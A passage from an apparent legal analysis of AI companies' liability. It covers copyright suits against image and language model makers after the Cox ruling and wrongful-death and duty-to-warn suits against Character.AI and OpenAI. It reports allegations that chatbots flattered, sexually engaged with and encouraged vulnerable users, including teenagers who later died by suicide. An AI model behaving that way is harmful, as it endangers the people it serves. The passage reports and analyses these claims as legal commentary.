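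Advertisements like these leave little doubt about what the company was offering. Customers who see a famous superhero in an advertisement for a generator will understand that they can make such pictures too. An advertisement showing an original cartoon cat would demonstrate the generator's abilities without inviting anyone to copy a film character.

The same studios are suing Midjourney, another image generator, but the evidence that it encouraged infringement is less certain. In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, arguing that there was no evidence it had displayed copyrighted material or encouraged users to produce it (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The studios answered that *Cox* does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To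 Trim Copyright Case*). Midjourney replied on 25 August that the studios were relying partly on the conduct of third parties for whom it was not responsible (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026).

That dispute could decide the claim, because pictures of film characters that Midjourney chose and promoted would be much better evidence of intent than pictures its fans posted on their own initiative. The fans' posts would show that infringement happens and perhaps that Midjourney knows about it.

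As of early December 2026, no ruling on the motion has been publicly reported, and the parties are still gathering evidence. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) reports a 29 September order on how Midjourney must hand over the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model.

### Tools for collecting pirated works

Other claims have survived because they concern a narrow tool for obtaining training data. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors sued NVIDIA over its NeMo Megatron Framework, a toolkit that companies use to build language models. NVIDIA argued that the toolkit, like Cox's internet service, had many lawful uses.

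The authors instead targeted particular scripts in the toolkit, which allegedly served only to download and prepare The Pile, a dataset that included pirated books. On 5 May 2026 a federal judge in California held that these scripts plausibly had no lawful use. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) notes that the ruling rests on allegations, and that the authors have yet to prove that The Pile contained their books.

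Much therefore depends on how small a part of a product a court examines. Almost any large system has lawful uses, but a small enough part of it may have only an unlawful one. A language model would be difficult to treat as tailored to infringement, because people also use it to write letters, debug programs and translate. A copyright owner might instead focus on a feature that fetches and displays entire articles, as Cohere's allegedly did. But such a feature can also fetch public-domain texts and pages whose owners have given permission, so it resembles the Betamax more than NVIDIA's scripts.

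In a case brought by the adult-film company Strike 3 Holdings, Judge Lee had to apply *Cox* to a company's own employees. The plaintiffs allege that IP addresses linked to Meta were used to download at least 2,396 of their films through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also upload pieces of it to others. They say Meta wanted the films to train AI models, which Meta disputes. The downloads seemed to be selected by keyword. On one day they included pornography, cartoons and a reality show, all with "teen" in the file name.

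The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* (2026), dated 11 June, allowed the case against Meta to proceed. Judge Lee held that merely giving employees access to servers and networks would not make Meta liable after *Cox*. But Meta had allegedly created an algorithm and private cloud systems for downloading by BitTorrent, and she treated those as active steps to encourage infringement. Meta's alleged orders to use BitTorrent also established its knowledge.

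The inducement theory fits awkwardly here because courts would ordinarily treat a company that orders its employees to copy films as copying them itself. The plaintiffs also claim that the company copied the films directly, and Lee allowed that claim.

The contributory claim in *Kadrey v. Meta* is newer than those the newspapers abandoned. The authors had sued Meta for using pirated books to train its models. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in 2025 that the training was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The claim that Meta had shared the books through BitTorrent remained, and Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* calls it "the last live part of the case".

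The authors then asked to add a contributory infringement claim. According to the law firm McKool Smith, the claim appeared to concern the books that Meta uploaded to other people while downloading. They received permission to add it at almost the same time as *Cox* was decided (Ritti and Whitford, 2026, *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies*).

*Cox* fits these facts poorly because Meta was allegedly sending pieces of pirated books to strangers, not selling the public a service. Meta could still argue that it wanted only faster downloads and was indifferent to what the strangers received. It has called the uploads "part-and-parcel" of a fair use. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of a ruling on whether the new claim meets the *Cox* test.

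### Ignoring a hundred notices

One early ruling suggests that a company may still be liable for ignoring notices. In *Michael Grecco Productions v. Twitter*, a photographer alleged that he had sent more than 100 notices about his pictures and that Twitter (now X) did nothing. On 31 March 2026, six days after *Cox*, a California federal judge let his claims continue. She distinguished the Supreme Court's decision in a footnote, because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement.

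Frankfurt Kurnit infers that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness to specific infringement. That inference is hard to reconcile with Justice Thomas's opinion. He mentioned Cox's warnings to show that it had not encouraged its subscribers to infringe, not to suggest that every provider must send them. He also cited *Grokster* for the point that failing to prevent infringement is not enough by itself for liability. Justice Sotomayor, who disliked the rule, understood it to leave Cox free to stop responding to infringement notices.

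A company that ignores notices and also promotes infringing material would be more exposed to liability. Its inaction could support other evidence of intent, as the lack of filters did in *Grokster*. But if *Grecco* means that ignoring a precise notice is enough by itself, an appeals court may well reject it.

### The routes that remain

Copyright owners can still sue an AI company over an infringing output in several ways, and knowledge has a different role in each:

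| Claim | What the owner must prove | Role of the company's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | The company itself copied protected material | None for liability, but it can increase damages |
| Vicarious infringement | A user infringed, and the company could supervise the infringement and profited directly from it | None |
| Inducement | A user infringed, and the company actively encouraged it | Can support other evidence of intent |
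| Service tailored to infringement | A user infringed with a service that has no substantial lawful use | Little, because the nature of the service shows the intent |

The Supreme Court declined to review vicarious infringement in *Cox*, so the rule for vicarious liability is unchanged. The main difficulty for copyright owners is proving that the defendant had a direct financial interest in the infringement. Cox charged for internet access whether or not a subscriber infringed. A chatbot company might also charge a flat fee, but copyright owners can argue that the ability to reproduce songs or characters attracts subscribers. In the Strike 3 case, Judge Lee accepted that better training data could draw users to Meta's models, and found this a sufficient financial interest at that stage.

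Direct infringement will probably be the main route to liability. The complaint against Midjourney shows why there is a dispute over who did the copying. Radel-Cormann (2025), in *[US] Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* cites the prompt "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie". The user chose the character and asked for something close to the film, which supports treating the user as the copier. But the user did not supply a picture of Chewbacca, and the studios say that Midjourney itself reproduced and displayed the character.

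In the MiniMax case, the studios alleged that the generated pictures often contained costumes, accessories and background details the user had not requested. A photocopier also reproduces details its user never describes, but the user supplies the original. With an image generator, the operator did the training that made those details possible.

Randall McCarthy, a patent and copyright lawyer, raises a different objection in Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*. Users may alter a generated picture, and he says nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting". This defence is stronger for a user who turns the picture into a parody than for an operator that has already delivered a near-perfect copy.

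### Knowledge and the size of the award

What an AI company knew can greatly increase the damages it owes for direct infringement, because wilfulness raises the usual maximum for statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work. Infringement is usually wilful if the company knew that its conduct infringed or recklessly disregarded that possibility.

Suppose, as before, that a company tests its model on 500 protected songs and finds that the model reproduces the lyrics of 200. If the company releases the model unchanged and is liable for those 200 songs, the maximum award without wilfulness is 200 × $30,000, or $6 million. If the infringement was wilful, the maximum is 200 × $150,000, or $30 million. The test results now matter much more for damages than for liability.

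The results could also matter for songs the company never tested. Since the model reproduced 40% of the sample, the company had good reason to expect it to reproduce many other songs. A copyright owner could argue that releasing the model was reckless with respect to those songs too, even though nobody at the company knew which ones it would copy. A single copied verse in millions of answers would not support this argument.

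*Supreme Court Takes Up Cox Communications Copyright Infringement Case* recounts that Cox had also asked the justices to decide whether merely knowing of another person's infringement is enough to make the defendant's own infringement wilful. The Fourth Circuit had held that it is. The Supreme Court did not reach the question because it held that Cox was not liable at all, which left no damages to assess.

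A directly liable AI company cannot rely on that gap for long, because the relevant knowledge would be about its own copying. It could argue that it honestly and reasonably believed the copying was fair use. That belief is easier to defend for training, which some judges have found lawful, than for reproducing a whole song.

Bloomberg Government reports that Anthropic faced potential liability of more than $1 trillion for downloading books from pirate libraries, and settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. At $150,000 per work, damages would reach $1 trillion with about 6.7 million works.

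Evidence about individual employees will help plaintiffs prove wilfulness. On 19 October 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download two large pirate libraries or to use BitTorrent to do so, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026). The order covers *Kadrey* and four related suits. Plaintiffs can then ask those people under oath what they knew about the source of the books and what advice they received.

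Before *Cox*, an AI company that studied its filter's failures could gain the knowledge that made it liable for its users' infringement. That risk is now smaller, and a filter can help show that the company did not encourage copying. But a company that studies the failures and does not fix them still creates evidence of wilfulness. The decision also removes one reason to look for failures, since ignoring complaints about users is no longer enough on its own to make a company a contributory infringer.

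### Whether a chatbot is like an internet connection

Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) predicted that *Cox* would have "profound implications" for AI companies. But an internet provider's role is very different from a chatbot company's. Cox carried files between other people and could not see or directly control how subscribers used their connections. A chatbot company trains the model, receives every request, and runs the software that generates the answer.

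The test in *Cox* applies to AI companies despite these differences. Thomas did not limit it to internet providers, and he took it from cases about video recorders and file-sharing software. If a user is the infringer, the company's greater knowledge and control do not make it liable for contributory infringement without proof of intent.

The differences matter more to the earlier question of who made the copy. An investigator asked Cohere's model about undecided voters and allegedly received most of a *New Yorker* article. An ordinary user who asked the same question would not know that the answer was copied. If the law treats that user as the copier, the user is directly liable, because direct infringement does not require knowledge. The company would escape contributory liability unless it had intended the infringement, even with a record of the answer and perhaps a letter from the publisher.

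When a model produces protected text that the user did not ask for, treating the user as the copier would put liability on the person who knew least and could do least to prevent the copying. This is a good reason to treat the operator as the copier instead. The comparison with an internet provider is more reasonable when a user deliberately works around the operator's safeguards to extract a particular song's lyrics. The user then chooses the work and causes the copying, and the operator has tried to stop it, although it still supplied a model that could reproduce the lyrics.

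## Deaths of users: foreseeable harm and knowledge of the person

When a family sues an AI company over a user's death, it usually doesn't matter whether the chatbot's output was true, because even accurate information or a sympathetic reply can endanger a person in crisis. A defamation claim, by contrast, concerns a false statement, and a public figure has to prove what the company believed about it. For a wrongful death claim, the family has to show that the company should have guarded against this kind of harm, or that its product was defective, and that the failure or defect caused the death.

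The company may also have much more information about the victim than it would in a libel case. Nobody at OpenAI had heard of the accusation against Mark Walters until he sued. A user who dies may have sent a chatbot thousands of messages, and software may have scored those messages for signs of danger.

### Claims that do not require knowledge of the user

Families usually bring negligence claims together with two kinds of product liability claims. As in the libel cases, negligence depends on whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not on whether the company knew who would suffer it.

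A claim for failure to warn concerns what people could have known about a product's risks when the company supplied it. In California, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that were "known or knowable" from the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The state's Supreme Court confirmed this in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case. "Knowable" covers constructive knowledge of a risk, not of a customer. The rule is stricter than negligence because a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that a reasonable company would have thought the risk too small to mention.

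A claim for defective design mainly concerns the product. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff in California can prove a defect by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect in a foreseeable use. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Neither test depends on what the manufacturer knew, although its internal studies may be the best evidence of the size of the risk.

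These claims generally do not require the company to have known of the particular user. John McGinnis, a law professor quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), objects that strict liability for AI would discourage systems that do more good than harm. *Barker*'s second test partly answers this objection because it takes the benefits into account. But the jury hears about one death in detail and does not hear from the people the chatbot helped.

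### Garcia: a duty based on a general risk

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the first detailed ruling on these claims. Megan Garcia had sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The ruling sets out her allegations, which Judge Anne Conway had to assume were true.

In 2021 two Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, wanted to release LaMDA, a chatbot model, to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some of its employees had worried that users would "ascribe too much meaning" to such a model's text. The engineers left and founded Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people chat with invented characters.

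Sewell started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. It was then rated suitable for children aged 12 and over. He exchanged romantic and sexual messages with characters based on *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and did worse at school. His parents sent him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

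The companies argued that they had no duty to protect Sewell. Florida law normally requires only those who have taken custody of a person, such as hospitals, to prevent that person's suicide. Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of Sewell, and Conway found no authority for her argument that control over the app was equivalent.

Conway found a duty on another basis. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court had held that anyone whose activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" must take precautions, and later cases add that the defendant must be able to control the risk. Garcia had alleged at length that the companies were aware of the app's inherent dangers. Conway held that by releasing the app they had created a foreseeable risk that they could control, and she did not rely on anything they knew about Sewell himself.

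One surviving claim did depend on facts about him. A Florida statute makes it a crime for people to intentionally simulate sexual activity online when they know, or should know, that the viewer is under 16. Garcia argued that breaking this law was automatically negligent. Conway let the claim continue because neither side had properly argued whether the messages counted as simulated sexual activity.

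### An app as a product

Strict product liability applies to products, and courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. For example, families have failed to recover damages from the makers of video games that allegedly inspired violence. But a Florida court accepted that the ride-hailing company Lyft's app was a product in a man's lawsuit over a crash that the app had allegedly caused by distracting a driver.

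Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions within the app". She listed design choices that Garcia had criticised: the company did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programmed the characters with human mannerisms.

The first few of these are easy to separate from the chatbot's words, but the mannerisms consist largely of words. Conway responded that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Taken literally, that would make almost any harmful answer a design defect, since a chatbot can only produce what its design allows. A later court could apply a narrower test by asking whether a particular safeguard would have prevented the harm.

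The companies also argued that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the chatbot's output. Conway agreed that the companies could invoke their users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. If courts decide that chatbot output is protected speech, they may set a stricter knowledge requirement than foreseeable risk, as *New York Times v. Sullivan* did for libel.

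The warning claim also survived. In Florida, a plaintiff who would not have read a warning cannot blame the harm on its absence, and the companies argued that Garcia had not shown she normally read or acted on such warnings. Conway did not require her to show this in a complaint, and accepted as sufficient Garcia's statement that she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the danger. The therapist's mistake supports Garcia's argument, because a warning to parents might have helped the adults identify the right cause.

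The only claim Conway dismissed on its merits was the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The alleged conduct was not outrageous enough under Florida law, and it was directed at Sewell when his mother was not present.

### What Google had to know

Google did not run the app, so Garcia needed separate grounds to hold it liable. She first argued that Google had supplied a component, the technology behind the model. This claim did not depend on Google knowing about a defect. Conway accepted it because Google had allegedly contributed its own AI technology and the computing services that the app could not have existed without.

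Garcia also claimed that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. This claim required Google to have actual knowledge of the other company's wrongdoing, so even recklessness would not have been enough. Conway thought that Google's internal research on the dangers of its models made such knowledge plausible. She compared the situation with a case in which a bank's fraud investigator had looked into a customer's accounts and quickly noticed unusual activity.

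The comparison makes Garcia's case look stronger than it is. The bank's investigator had examined the fraudster's accounts, whereas Google's researchers had studied Google's models before Character.AI existed. Their work shows that Google knew such systems could mislead people, but it is weaker evidence that Google knew another company's app was defective. Even on Conway's reading, Google had to know about the product, though it did not have to know about Sewell.

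In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle. JURIST reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. Nolan (2026) writes in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the agreement was "in principle" and covered several suits. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the companies had been careless or whether the app had caused Sewell's death. Goldman had suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope" about how such cases will end.

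### Raine: general knowledge and one teenager's scores

Matthew and Maria Raine's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleges both general and specific knowledge. Their son Adam, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later discussed suicide with it at length. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued that August. The details below come from their amended complaint of October 2025, Edelson PC's *Raine v. OpenAI*.

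The Raines' allegations of general knowledge concern GPT-4o. They say that OpenAI designed it to be flattering, human-like and hard to stop using, and that executives knew this would endanger vulnerable users. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week to launch the model a day before a Google event.

Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's written rules for the model. Guidelines from 2022 required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced them with rules under which ChatGPT should let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources where applicable, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

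The Raines describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the quoted words are narrower. A boy who writes that he feels hopeless is not asking for content that promotes self-harm. The rule change is still useful evidence for the Raines, because OpenAI must have thought about how its model should respond to suicidal users in general.

Test results may be stronger evidence. GPT-4o had scored 100% on a self-harm test that used single questions. When OpenAI later tested it on conversations with several exchanges, the score fell to 73.5%. The lower score is evidence that the weakness was knowable, since nothing obvious prevented OpenAI from running the longer test before the launch. It does not prove what the company knew while Adam was alive, because OpenAI published it in August 2025, four months after his death. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned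 over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long conversations. An important question in discovery will be when it learned this.

The Raines' allegations of specific knowledge rest on OpenAI's moderation software, which they say scored every message and image for signs of self-harm:

| Alleged record of Adam's use | Figure |
|---|---|
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged messages with a score above 50% | 181 |
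| Flagged messages with a score above 90% | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week, December 2024 | 2 to 3 |
| Flagged messages per week, April 2025 | More than 20 |
| Average daily use by March 2025 | 3.7 hours |

ChatGPT's memory feature had allegedly also stored his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". On the night he died, he uploaded a photograph that his parents consider an unmistakable sign of danger, but it allegedly received a self-harm score of 0%.

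More than half of the messages the software flagged scored 50% or less, so each was a weak signal on its own. The 23 highest scores and the rising weekly count are much harder to dismiss. The Raines say that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" that Adam was in crisis. This suggests that OpenAI could have run such an analysis but did not, which would be evidence of carelessness more than of knowledge.

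### OpenAI's answer

In a November 2025 filing, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had reported serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, dating from several years before he used it. OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he repeatedly asked people he trusted for help and was ignored (Insurance Journal, 2025). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing".

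The referrals help OpenAI argue that it took reasonable care, since they show that a safeguard worked at least some of the time. They also help the Raines, because if the software recommended help more than 100 times, it repeatedly detected signs of danger in one user's messages, and a reasonable company might have done something different after the tenth or fiftieth referral. The weight of the referrals also depends on what else appeared in the same answers.

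Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not defeat the claim by themselves. Under a long-standing rule of injury law, a defendant who harms an unusually vulnerable person must pay for the full harm, even if a less vulnerable person would have suffered less. But the Raines still have to show that ChatGPT was a cause of Adam's death, and OpenAI can point to his history of suicidal thoughts as another explanation.

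OpenAI's filing, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, also attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". The company pointed out that its terms prohibited asking for advice about self-harm and told users not to rely on output as their only source of information.

"Unforeseeable" is the weakest word in that list, because a company that forbids a particular use has evidently foreseen it. JURIST reports OpenAI's own estimate, from October 2025, that about 1.2 million of its 800 million users (0.15%) discuss suicide with ChatGPT each week. The terms of use may not help much either, because American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts. Garcia used that rule to reject any contract her son had made.

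### From a foreseeable risk to a cause of death

In negligence, general foreseeability normally establishes only a duty of care, so it does not by itself make OpenAI liable for every suicide that follows a conversation with ChatGPT. The family must still prove that the company breached the duty and that the breach caused the death. The Florida court in *McCain* explained that foreseeability matters to both duty and causation. A duty arises if the defendant's activity created a broad zone of risk. Causation depends on whether the defendant's conduct foreseeably and substantially caused the specific injury.

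In California, OpenAI may even dispute that it owed a duty. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued a church whose pastors had counselled their suicidal son before he died. The state's Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, and that knowing of the danger did not by itself create a duty to prevent his suicide. OpenAI could argue that, like the pastors, it tried to help and failed. The Raines can answer that ChatGPT was a source of the danger because it encouraged their son.

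If a court decides that OpenAI merely failed to rescue Adam, even specific knowledge of his condition might not create a duty. But if the court decides that OpenAI's product increased the danger, a foreseeable risk to users like him should be enough. Whether a duty exists therefore depends less on detailed knowledge of one person than one might expect.

On breach, the Raines say that OpenAI should have ended conversations about suicide, as it does when users ask for copyrighted text. The copyright refusals show that automatic refusals were technically possible. But cutting off a suicidal person could do more harm than refusing to print a song, by leaving them feeling rejected. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended a less drastic response, in which ChatGPT would immediately say that it is not human and direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line.

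The available figures support simple precautions of that kind. In an interview that the complaint quotes, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. Both figures are rough, but they suggest that about 1 in 800 of the 1.2 million users who raise the subject each week die that week. That risk easily justifies showing them a crisis number, and perhaps using a version of the model that is much more careful in long conversations, but it would not justify calling the police about each of them.

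Altman's figure is not evidence of causation, because people already at risk are more likely to bring up suicide. To prove causation, the Raines will need evidence about Adam. They allege that his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April, after OpenAI changed its rules in February, and that messages about self-harm increased tenfold. The timing fits their theory, but it would also fit a depression worsening for other reasons. The conversations are better evidence, particularly if his plans changed in response to ChatGPT's outputs.

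Courts have often treated suicide as a person's own decision, which breaks the chain of causation. A California case, *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), made an exception where the defendant's wrong had caused an uncontrollable impulse. A family can argue that the rule makes little sense when suicide is the danger that the missing safeguard was supposed to reduce. Product liability claims face the same problem because the defect or missing warning must also have caused the death.

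### What knowledge of the individual adds

Knowledge of a particular user mainly affects what counts as reasonable care. A precaution that would be excessive for all 1.2 million people may be obvious for a 16-year-old with 23 messages scored above 90%. The company could have a trained employee read the conversation, or switch the user to a more restrictive model. These steps cost more per person than a crisis message, but far fewer people would need them.

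The complaint describes software monitoring Adam's messages but no employee reading them, and a score in a database is not the same as an employee's belief. This may not matter much for negligence. If a hospital's monitor sounds an alarm and the hospital has assigned nobody to listen for it, the hospital can hardly defend itself by saying that no nurse knew. OpenAI could not safely avoid the problem by switching off its software either, because a jury might find that a careful company would have kept monitoring.

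Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which punish the defendant instead of compensating the family. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of oppression, fraud or malice. Malice here means either an intention to injure or despicable conduct with a wilful and conscious disregard for the safety of "others", and is unrelated to the libel rule of the same name. The defendant must therefore have been aware of the danger, and constructive knowledge is not enough.

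The word "others" means that the defendant need not have known the victim. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was dangerous, and its managers had decided against inexpensive improvements. A California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages for Grimshaw, although nobody at Ford had known of him.

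The Raines' case for punitive damages resembles Grimshaw's. They accuse OpenAI of consciously disregarding the safety of "minor users like Adam", a category of users rather than Adam alone. The closest equivalent of Ford's crash tests would be a result from before April 2025 showing that the safeguards often failed in long conversations, together with a decision to leave the model unchanged. A general awareness that some users are suicidal would be much weaker evidence, because every company with hundreds of millions of customers has some who are suicidal.

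California also requires that an officer, director or managing agent of the company acted with malice. This limits the value of Adam's scores, because Altman is unlikely to have seen them and a junior employee who had read the messages would not usually qualify. The scores would matter more if they helped identify an executive who had approved a policy of taking no action however many high-scoring messages a user sent. That executive would not need to have heard of Adam, but the jury could see from the number of Adam's flagged messages what the policy meant in practice.

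In *Grimshaw*, Lilly Gray's relatives could not recover punitive damages because California does not allow them in a wrongful death claim, which compensates relatives for their own loss. It does allow them in a survival action, in which the estate pursues claims the dead person could have brought. The Raines therefore ask for punitive damages only on their son's claims, and for compensation on their own claims.

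### The other suits

OpenAI faces many similar cases. In November 2025, seven suits claimed that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide or harmful delusions even when they had no earlier mental health problems (Fortune, 2025). If the plaintiffs can prove that, OpenAI will find it harder to blame earlier risk factors than in the Raines' case. One of the suits concerns Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old whose family says GPT-4o caused both his mental illness and his suicide (McGuireWoods, *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong*, 2025). He was an adult, so arguments about age checks and warnings to parents are of little use to his family.

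At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco granted a request to coordinate a group of these suits, including Shamblin's, so that one judge can handle their shared evidence and legal questions. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases and reports that Murphy put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Coordination suits the evidence of general knowledge, since every family wants the same test results and internal messages about GPT-4o, but causation will still differ from user to user.

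More families sued in 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three suits on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The same week, eight state attorneys general filed their own cases against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares the attorneys general's cases to earlier claims against Meta.

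The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Their causation argument may be simpler than the Raines' in their suicide case, because doctors can explain the effects of stopping an anti-seizure drug. OpenAI would also struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable, since it tests its models on medical questions.

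Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after conversations with ChatGPT. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court over his suicide, and her estate sued in state court over her killing. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the federal case or pause it until the state case ended. According to Daily Journal (2026), he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. Both estates allege negligence and defective design, but Adams's estate has to show what duty OpenAI owed to a person its user attacked.

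## Violence against others: flagged users and the duty to warn

Suzanne Adams's estate faces an obstacle that her son's does not, because American law does not normally require anyone to stop another person from committing a crime, or to warn the victim or the police. For example, someone who overhears a stranger planning a robbery can legally tell nobody. Colin Doyle, a law professor whom LMU quotes on the lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada, says the legal system "disfavors" making a company responsible for "independent actions of others".

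The rule has exceptions for special relationships. The relationship can be with the dangerous person, as when a prison holds a violent inmate, or with the potential victim, as when a school has charge of its pupils.

The rule also offers little protection to a defendant who helped create the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station, although nobody there knew who the teenagers were.

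People attacked by a chatbot user can therefore make two kinds of claim. If they argue the chatbot made the user more dangerous, a foreseeable risk may be enough, as in the suits over users' own deaths. If they argue the company should have reported the user, they need to show a special relationship, and what the company knew about that user matters much more.

### What *Tarasoff* requires

The best-known duty to warn comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers questioned him, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her.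 The psychologist's superior then ordered that nobody take further action. Tarasoff was in Brazil at the time, and no one warned her or her parents. Poddar killed her in October, after she came home.

California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. That might mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. The rule covers constructive as well as actual knowledge, but both concern one patient, so a therapist who knows only that some patients become violent has no particular person to warn.

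The therapists' duty arose from their special relationship with Poddar, not from knowledge of the threat alone. The campus police had also heard about the threat, but the court held that they owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no special relationship with her or with Poddar.

In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the court held that a county had no duty to warn local parents or the police about a young offender it released, because his threat did not point to an identifiable victim. He had said he would kill a child in his neighbourhood, without saying which one, and he killed a boy within a day of his release.

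California's legislature has since narrowed the rule for therapists. A therapist is now generally liable for failing to protect others only if the patient communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim, not merely because a better therapist would have recognised the danger.

### Tumbler Ridge: what OpenAI has confirmed

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

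The first seven suits were filed in federal court in San Francisco in April. NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026) describes the complaint on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old severely injured in the attack. The complaint alleges that the safety team wanted OpenAI to contact the authorities, but the company's leaders chose only to deactivate the account. Later suits allege more specifically that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked the report. OpenAI denies this, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

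| Event | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| An automated system had flagged it for "gun violence activity and planning" | Alleged |
| Safety staff reviewed the conversations and urged managers to alert the police | Alleged |
| The global affairs team overruled them | Alleged, and denied by OpenAI |
| OpenAI did not alert the police | Confirmed by OpenAI |
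| Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| OpenAI should have acted on the second account | Alleged |

The Wall Street Journal reported that employees had debated whether to call the police and that the company decided against it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). A debate is weaker evidence than a recommendation, since some employees may have thought the danger too remote.

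Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". His apology does not establish that the law required a report or that anyone at OpenAI expected a shooting. OpenAI's statement about the second account also does not show that its staff knew of that account before the attack.

### The dispute over where to hold the trial

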